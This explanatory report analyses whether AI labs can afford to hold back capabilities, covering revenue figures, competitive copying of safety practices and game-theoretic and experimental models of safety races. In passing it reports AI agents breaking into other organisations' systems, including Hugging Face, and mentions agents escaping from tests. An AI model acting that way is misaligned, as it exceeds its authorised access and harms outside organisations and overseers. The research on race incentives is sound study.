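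That growth continued after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Buyers may not have seen the incidents as a reason to leave, may have trusted Anthropic to fix the problem, or may have had no better alternative. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they run only to September, which is early for a large company to have changed supplier.

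OpenAI is a harder test of Zuckerberg's view, because its agents attacked Hugging Face, which many of its customers use. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, though the later figure comes from Axios, which relied on unnamed sources. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July, which fits the revenue Anthropic later reported for the quarter. If the OpenAI figures are even roughly right, it gained on Anthropic while newspapers were covering the attack. Astra also launched in those weeks, and buyers seem to have cared more about the new model than about the attack.

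Buyers punish some safety measures. Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

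That dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how capable the model is, so it isn't strictly a case of capability restraint. But it does show that a powerful buyer can punish a lab for having limits. There is no good survey evidence here on how ordinary businesses weigh safety against price and performance, which Zuckerberg's claim needs. His claim is more plausible for faults that hurt the buyer directly, such as a model deleting a customer's files, than for harm to outsiders.

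### Why growth doesn't prove that restraint was cheap

Anthropic's rapid sales growth doesn't show that the Mythos delay did no harm. Suppose second-quarter revenue would have been 20% higher with Mythos on general sale. It would have been $13.8 billion instead of $11.5 billion, and would have multiplied by 2.9 instead of 2.4. An outsider who saw only the actual growth could not have detected the $2.3 billion in lost revenue.

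Short pauses are hard to detect for a similar reason. At the recent rate, two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch AI's index, which is far less than the uncertainty in any one model's score.

Labs also choose when to hold back. Amodei believed that Anthropic had a lead of several months when it kept Mythos from the public. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company in that position can afford to miss a few months of sales. One that is running out of money or losing customers probably won't hold a model back. A comparison of labs that held back with labs that didn't is therefore partly a comparison of strong companies with weak ones, and the strong ones may have been able to hold back because they were already successful.

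The main rivals were also holding back at about the same time. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It published this at the end of August, days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Each lab's pause therefore reduced the ground the other lost by pausing. The summer of 2026 is better evidence of what happens when two leading labs slow down together, without an agreement, than of what happens when one slows down alone.

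A longer pause could also be much more expensive now than these were. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft on computing, and it would still owe most of that money if it stopped training or withheld a product for half a year.

### Did others copy the restraint?

Amodei accepts that holding back has a downside, but he thinks it can change how rivals behave. In what he calls a "race to the top", one lab shows that a responsible practice is workable, job candidates and sometimes customers favour it, and other labs adopt it to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls these forces "very strong" and says people underestimate them because they work quietly and without central direction.

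Amodei's main evidence is the reasons candidates gave for joining Anthropic, but in 2026 they also had a financial reason to join. Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that revaluing some of its investors' holdings produced a $72.4 billion accounting loss in six months. Someone who joins for the shares as well as the mission may mention only the mission to the company they turned down. A better test would be whether labs that adopted a practice then won back candidates they had been losing, but Amodei offers no evidence of this.

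The best example of copying came in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The White House accord that followed advocated similar steps across the industry. However, market forces had hardly had time to take effect. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and politicians were calling for action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

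Hosting embedded evaluators also sets a lab back much less than delaying a model. Of the nine costly decisions that Amodei listed in October, only the Mythos delay and the biology filters clearly made Anthropic's products less capable. The others include support for a California safety law and for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. OpenAI later restricted Astra's hacking functions much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. But US officials had already forced OpenAI to release an earlier model in tiers, so OpenAI may have been following the officials rather than Anthropic.

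In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz compares Amodei's list with one from Calvin, which includes a team designing custom chips, $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the company's decision to drop its promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices came at substantial cost.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that rivals copy a leading lab's safety practices but also try to catch up with its models. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added competition if even the best lab's precautions are far from good enough, as he believes they are. Someone who thinks careful engineering can make advanced AI safe will view this tradeoff much more favorably, so part of the dispute is about how hard the safety problem is.

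Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also writes that a company can influence others for the better without leading, though less powerfully. This is hard to reconcile with a comment Anthropic made after the White House accord, included in Calvin's list, that "you can't do safety from second place". If a company in second place has enough influence over others, Anthropic could have held back more than it did.

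Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the race started anyway, which counts a little against Mowshowitz. Anthropic is a far more important competitor now. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. Any rival that believes this has a reason to try to build such AI first.

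## Why do simple models of an AI race predict that safety loses?

Simple models of an AI race usually predict that safety loses because they assume that careful work slows a lab down and that whoever finishes first takes most of the reward. A lab that drops some precautions then has a better chance of winning, and its rivals drop some of theirs to keep up. But the same models can produce races in which every lab stays careful, so they are more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

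### Capability minus safety

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it to study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. In the model, each lab has a capability c, which is how fast it could build a world-changing AI if it ignored safety. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster destroys everything of value for all the labs, including the winner.

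A losing lab's payoff depends on enmity, e, which measures how bad it is for one lab to see another win. At e = 0 the lab doesn't mind losing, at 0.4 losing is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad. A win without a disaster is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, so the winner's expected payoff is s, its chance of avoiding a disaster. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because it also needs the winner to avoid a disaster.

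If the labs know one another's capabilities, the leader can work out how much safety it can afford. Call its lead over the second lab Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second lab can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second lab, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as es is no greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

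s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would cut that chance to 20%.

This is a formula for what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It also implies that close races are dangerous. If two labs are equally capable, both choose no safety and disaster is certain, even if they dislike losing only a little. Neither can reduce the risk by being careful alone, because the careful lab would lose and the careless winner would cause the disaster anyway.

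Extra rivals raise the risk by shrinking the leading lab's advantage. If each lab's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best two of n labs is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 1, the average gap is 1/3 for two labs and 1/6 for five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that better information can raise the risk too. Suppose no lab knows anyone's capability, even its own. A small cut in safety then improves a lab's chance of winning only slightly, and in equilibrium every lab chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If every lab instead knows all the labs' capabilities, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead over the second-place lab. The table gives the chance of disaster in both cases when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

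| Number of labs | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

The 42% risk for two labs is an average over different kinds of races. In a quarter of them the gap is at least 0.5, and the leader can be fully safe and still win. In the rest, the labs learn that they are closer than that, and the average risk is 56%. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have been in this closer group in June 2026, when their best models were less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index.

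The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on the same scale. The model also assumes that every lab loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Real safety measures vary much more, from filters that take almost no resources to run to delays that set a lab back by months.

### Working through a race with numbers

In Armstrong's model, labs choose once and earn nothing until the race ends. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), they choose between safe and unsafe work in every round and earn money along the way. Safe work costs c and moves a lab forward at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves it at a higher speed, s (which no longer stands for safety). The labs share each round's market revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first lab to finish wins a prize, B, and labs that finish together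 split it.

A lab that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The disaster ruins only the lab that caused it, unlike in Armstrong's model.

The original game also includes a chance that somebody catches the unsafe lab. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, leave that out, which makes the payoffs easier to follow. If a race at safe speed takes W rounds, a lab earns on average, per round:

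- B/2W + b/2 − c, if both labs are safe
- b/(s + 1) − c, if it is safe and its rival is not
- (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)), if it is unsafe and its rival is safe
- (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2), if both are unsafe

The prize is multiplied by s in the last two lines because an unsafe lab finishes in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth more per round.

Suppose revenue is 4 a round, safety costs 1 a round, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 10 a round at the safe speed. Two safe labs each get half the prize and half the revenue, minus the cost of safety, which is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. A safe lab with an unsafe rival gets no prize and a smaller share of revenue, which leaves 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 after paying for safety. Unsafe work raises the value of the prize to 10 × 1.5 = 15 a round. Before allowing for disaster, an unsafe lab therefore gets 15 + 2.4 = 17.4 against a safe rival and 7.5 + 2 =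 9.5 against another unsafe one. Multiplying the unsafe lab's totals by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the following payoffs.

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 13.92 | 7.6 | 0.6 | Both prefer racing |
| 60% | 6 | 6.96 | 3.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 6 | 5.22 | 2.85 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |
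| 95% | 6 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.6 | Safety always pays |

At a risk of 60%, a lab whose rival is careful earns 6.96 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If its rival cuts corners, it earns 3.8 by doing the same and 0.6 by being careful. Both labs therefore cut corners and earn 3.8 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. At 70%, a lab does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but it still does better by cutting corners if it expects its rival to do so. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at risks between about 37% and 66%, and a stag hunt between about 66% and 94%. Above that, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

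These are enormous risks. A lab that saw a 5% chance of ruining itself by cutting corners would be far above the top row of the table, where both labs prefer racing to mutual caution. It wouldn't want an agreement to slow down, even a perfectly enforced one. This is true only because the payoffs leave out everyone except the labs.

The hazard externality is the part of the risk that falls on others and that the lab therefore doesn't count. Suppose unsafe work causes a disaster 70% of the time, but half of those disasters hurt only outsiders. The lab then faces a 35% risk of ruin. Two racing labs each get a payoff of about 6.2, slightly more than the 6 they would get if both were safe. The game would be a stag hunt if the labs bore the whole risk, but because they bear only half of it, both prefer a race to mutual safety.

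Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whatever has earned others more, rather than calculating like this. Broadly, the behaviour that takes over is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At a 70% risk, safe work averages 3.3 against such a rival and unsafe work about 4, so the population drifts towards unsafe work, even though developers would all choose to stay safe if everyone already were. In the worked example, the drift reverses only when the risk passes about 75%.

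When the prize is much larger than the revenue earned along the way and unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, unsafe work takes over at any risk below 1 − 1/(3s). At any risk above 1 − 1/s, the developers would be better off if all of them were safe. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, it therefore takes over against the developers' shared interest at risks between 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues find that adding competitors widens this range. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

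This makes Carlsmith's suggestion that AI development may be a stag hunt less reassuring. In much of the range where labs face a stag hunt, cautious labs would lose to careless ones unless they had good reason to trust each other.

Retaliation doesn't help much either if the prize is close. Askell and colleagues argued that companies that interact repeatedly can punish a rival for cutting corners. Han and colleagues tested a strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's previous move. In a short race, an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead to win the prize, so copying it only makes both labs unsafe from then on.

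In a long race, where steady revenue matters more than the distant prize, safe and copying strategies do better than unsafe ones at a 60% risk. The outcome therefore depends largely on how close the labs think the finish is. If the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, as their employees wrote in July 2026, that belief would make them race in this game, even if it were wrong.

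### Laggards and safer technology

Dafoe argued that competitive pressure is greatest between equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds an exception. It models two states whose technical knowledge grows at random, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Greater capability improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

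If the leader and the laggard are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up, as Dafoe's earlier argument suggests. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it may gamble on a version it doesn't understand because it can't win otherwise. Catching up would then make the race safer. The leader may also take more risks in anticipation of the laggard's gamble.

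In Armstrong's formula, a longer lead always lets the leader be more careful, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a moderate lead over a bitter rival can be worse than no lead. It is unclear whether that result applies to AI companies as well as it might to rival states, because a company that comes second can still sell its product, and Askell and colleagues doubted that the race has a finish.

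The draft also finds that safety research can increase the total risk, because actors respond to a safer technology by using a more dangerous version of it. This could happen in Han's game. Suppose unsafe work carries a 70% risk of disaster, and two labs trust each other enough to stay safe, so the chance of disaster is zero. If researchers then lower the risk of unsafe work to 60%, each lab earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up running a 60% risk.

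Further safety improvements would eventually reduce the danger, and Stafford and colleagues expect this to start sooner when hostility is high. Bitter rivals are more willing to use even a dangerous version, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. The argument applies to decisions like Anthropic's general release of its Mythos-class models once it had better safeguards, although those safeguards may well have reduced the risk by more than the wider release increased it.

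Later models include one by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) and another by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) group both with Stafford's as studies of how uncertainty, information and strategic competition can encourage risky deployment or too little investment in safety. They say there has been little direct evidence of how people behave in such races, so they ran an experiment.

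### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. The payoffs came from Han's game, with nearly the same numbers as above. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

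Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. Someone who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A pair who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, while a pair who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

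After the first round, people chose unsafe more than half the time in all three groups: 64.0% of choices in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found practically no difference. They had also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't.

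The gap between the 10% group and the other two is about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. The gap is not significant in the regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

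The results fit the strict form of the theory poorly. An evolutionary model of this game in which players reliably copy success predicts unsafe play about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got much closer to the data by assuming that players often fail to copy the better strategy and sometimes switch at random. That assumption may be realistic, but the resulting model describes the results more than it predicts them.

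The rival's previous move affected players' choices more than the level of risk did. In the fullest analysis, a player whose opponent had been unsafe in the previous round had almost twice the odds of choosing unsafe play, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A different analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, cuts the estimated effect by more than half and leaves it just short of statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout.

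The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, for example from a 50% chance to 43%. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores first-round choices. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe choices also move players into the lead, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. The paper presents these analyses, which were not planned in advance, as exploratory.

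Another explanation, simpler than fear, is that players who expected to lose could collect extra money at no risk. An unsafe choice paid 1.4 units more than a safe one in every round, whatever the opponent did, and only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback. An AI company in second place has no such protection, since an unsafe model can cause a disaster whether or not its maker is leading.

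The experiment can't show that competition made people reckless, because everyone had a rival. Testing that would have required a comparison group who faced the same payments and setbacks alone. Some of them would presumably have chosen the unsafe option too, since it paid more in each round.

Small stakes make it harder still to draw conclusions about firms. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so a setback could only reduce their winnings. A lab that causes a disaster could lose its business, and its managers could end up in court, which might make it much more careful than the participants were. But the prize is also billions of times larger, and managers who have promised investors growth may feel that they have to come first. The experiment can't show which of these matters more.

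Participants also knew the exact risk and saw every move their rival made. Labs disagree about how dangerous their work is, and may learn of a rival's progress only when it releases a product. Players in the experiment could not talk to each other, make promises or ask for rules, and a setback harmed only the player who had it. The observed rate of unsafe play, 56% to 64%, therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an AI company would cut corners. The experiment is more useful for comparing versions of the game, for example by adding a way to make promises, as Fernández Domingos and Han suggest for future work.

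### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven AI models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

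Behaviour differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano barely reacted to the risk. GPT-5.4-nano resembled people on average but played differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

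Changing a one-sentence description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the models' unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This effect was much larger than any in the human experiment, where people's measured taste for risk made no detectable difference. But the description served as an instruction on how to play, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model has any attitude to risk of its own.

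It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The other models may do better, but sensible-looking choices don't prove that they understood the game, because a model trained to avoid harm might pick the option called "safe" because of its name.

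The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. Han's theory predicts that larger groups will be more reckless. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

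## Can profit-seeking rivals slow down without an agreement?

Rival labs can slow down without an agreement if a disaster would ruin all of them, they all think a disaster is likely enough, and they can see one another's progress. If any of these conditions fails, racing becomes much more likely. In Armstrong's model of the race, each lab chooses only once, so it can't respond to the others. Real labs watch their rivals and can change speed from month to month, so each can make its restraint depend on the others'.

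### Two companies and a safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. The hazard rate, or the risk of disaster at each moment, stays the same or rises as that company gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

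A company with capability A earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βA′), where A′ is its rival's capability, α measures how fast its own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance equally. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both keep exactly to the safety threshold (joint pacing), where g is the rate at which the threshold rises.

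Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and the companies discount future profits at a rate r. If they start level, on the threshold, with profits of 1 a year, each can expect a total of

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

The hazard works like an extra discount rate, because later profits arrive only if no disaster has happened. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

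λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year at the speed of safety research. Joint pacing is then better if the hazard is at least 5% a year. At that hazard, a race has a 39% chance of ending in disaster within ten years, so companies that care only about profit would accept a high risk of disaster before they wanted to slow down. They would want to slow down at a lower hazard if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

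The 5% figure shows which joint outcome the companies prefer, but each company chooses only its own speed, so it might race even though it would rather both slowed down.

### Three levels of danger

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that the possible equilibria change as the hazard crosses two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 in the example above, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. When the hazard rises with capability, they substitute the constant hazard that would make a race equally profitable.

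At hazards below 5%, the companies can't sustain pacing, because no threat from one can deter the other from racing. Suppose both are pacing and one starts to race for good. It is now the more advanced company, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival can be no further advanced than in a joint race. Whatever the rival does, the racing company therefore earns at least as much as it would if both raced, which at these hazards is more than it earns by pacing.

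Between 5% and 15%, pacing and racing are both equilibria, although both companies would earn more by pacing. Carlsmith's stag hunt can therefore also arise among companies that care only about profit. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is safe only until the rival catches up, and it loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, such a leader is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

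Some lab leaders talk as if they were in this middle range. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes both men. This is weak evidence, because their answers didn't commit them to anything.

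Above 15%, a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never will. The danger depends on the more advanced company, so a leader that keeps to the threshold removes all risk until its rival catches up, and it values that safe period more than its lead. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. The argument doesn't apply when two companies are exactly level, because one can't reduce the danger by slowing down while the other keeps racing.

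The companies may also race if they are already above the threshold, because a pause then doesn't make their existing models safe until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, two evenly matched companies in the example would be willing to wait about three years. If safety research needed longer than that, they would race, even though they would have paced from a safer starting point.

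Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies can go further safely and so give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But safety research could also reduce the hazard of going beyond the threshold, which would make racing more attractive, much as Stafford and colleagues found.

Retaliation works better here than in Han's short race because Fudenberg and Koh's race has no end. At hazards up to the upper cutoff, each company can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up, which is enough to sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. The threat would deter a lab much less if the lab expected automated AI research to settle the contest within a year or two.

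Even when profit-seeking companies cooperate, they may not choose the safest way to do it. Fudenberg and Koh construct another equilibrium in which two companies take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept periods of risky development. This equilibrium exists in the example with a 10% hazard and a 15% discount rate.

### Progress that rivals can't see

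So far we have assumed that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, outsiders can observe a lab's capability only some time after the lab has it internally. This delay, called the deployment gap, was about two months for Anthropic's Mythos models.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, before a new model is released and the rival can see it. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing is therefore ahead by (1 − g)L when its rival reacts. Both companies then race at full speed, so the rival never catches up, and the cheat earns extra profits until a disaster happens. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because it creates a larger permanent lead.

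The companies can tolerate a longer gap when racing is more dangerous. In the example, with a 15% discount rate, pacing lasts at a hazard of 5.5% only if the gap is no more than six months. The limit rises to about a year at 6% and nearly six years at 10%. At 15% or more, pacing can last however long the gap is, because a company whose rival is pacing would rather pace too, even if nobody would ever catch it cheating. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however long the gap is, at least for companies that start level.

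These limits shrink if the industry moves faster. If profit growth, discounting and hazard were all five times as high, the one-year limit would fall to about ten weeks. A gap as long as the one for Mythos would then take up most of those ten weeks.

The model assumes that only released AI systems make money or cause disasters. The Hugging Face break-in shows that unreleased systems can be dangerous too, since one of those involved was an unreleased research prototype. A company that cheats therefore takes on the risk immediately, which makes cheating less attractive than the model implies. But an unreleased system may also help its maker build the next one, which would make the hidden lead grow faster. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator.

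### Three labs and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a more pessimistic result. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest to serving customers.

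A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

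When the three labs race, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that limits every lab at once to the research share that gives them the highest joint payoff. Under that rule, they take 69 months and run a 5.8% risk. If every lab also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would be 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule.

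The common rule nearly halts capability research by limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. The labs still finish because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Over 69 months it grows nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than all the computing power a lab had at the start. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would allow 7.7% and leave a 47% risk.

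### The prize and the hazard externality

A month of delay gives safety research more time. Gan finds that labs under a common rule would accept the delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, while a lab deciding for itself would require 8.3%. These are absolute reductions, roughly equal to percentage points of risk when the risk is small.

One is the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by one lab would destroy three businesses, but the lab counts only the loss of its own. It therefore wants three times as much safety in return for a month's delay, or 0.75%. The other reason is the contest for the prize. Finishing a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning at its rivals' expense. With N labs, a discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a contest of strength κ, a lab requires

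Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

Under a common rule the contest drops out, because some lab wins the prize whatever the shared speed.

The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, but its share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage it might do is also more willing to take risks for the prize.

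Gan repeats the calculation for a world in which racing carries a 25% risk. All figures are percentages.

| | Racing risk of 75 | Racing risk of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91 | 69 |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 65 | 44 |

On average, then, the contest matters more than the externality if AI is very dangerous, but less if the danger is lower. Neither figure includes harm to the public, because the externality in this model counts only losses to the other labs. The common rule sets the speed that is best for the labs as a group, and a rule that counted everyone's losses could set an even slower one.

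Gan set the strength of the contest at the value that would make labs put half their computing power into research, rather than measuring it from how customers behave. The contest therefore explains whatever the other causes don't. The value is modest, though. A lead of seven weeks, the median on Epoch AI's index, would raise a lab's chance of beating one rival from 50% to 53%.

### What one lab achieves alone

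A lab that slows down alone achieves a little over a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. The table gives Gan's results, plus a last column calculated from his formulas.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk | Risk if all labs had the same limit | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
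| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The rivals slow down somewhat, but this contributes little to the fall in risk. If they had carried on at 50%, the most restrained lab would have lowered the risk to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard. The rivals' response lowers it by only four more points. With a smaller prize, they might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

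Gan's assumption differs greatly from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the more advanced company creates danger. In their model, if two labs are tied and one slows down while the other races, nobody is safer. Gan's assumption fits accidents that can happen at any lab, such as agents escaping from a test, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a danger that appears when anyone first builds a sufficiently capable system.

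By Gan's formulas, if a race is worth 100 to each of the three labs, the common rule is worth about 330 to each. A lab would get about 470 if it raced while the other two kept to the rule, and about 79 if it kept to the rule alone. These payoffs make the choice a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that restrains itself alone gives up nearly all its chance of the prize but loses only about a fifth of its expected value, partly because it keeps the rest of its business and partly because that business is more likely to survive.

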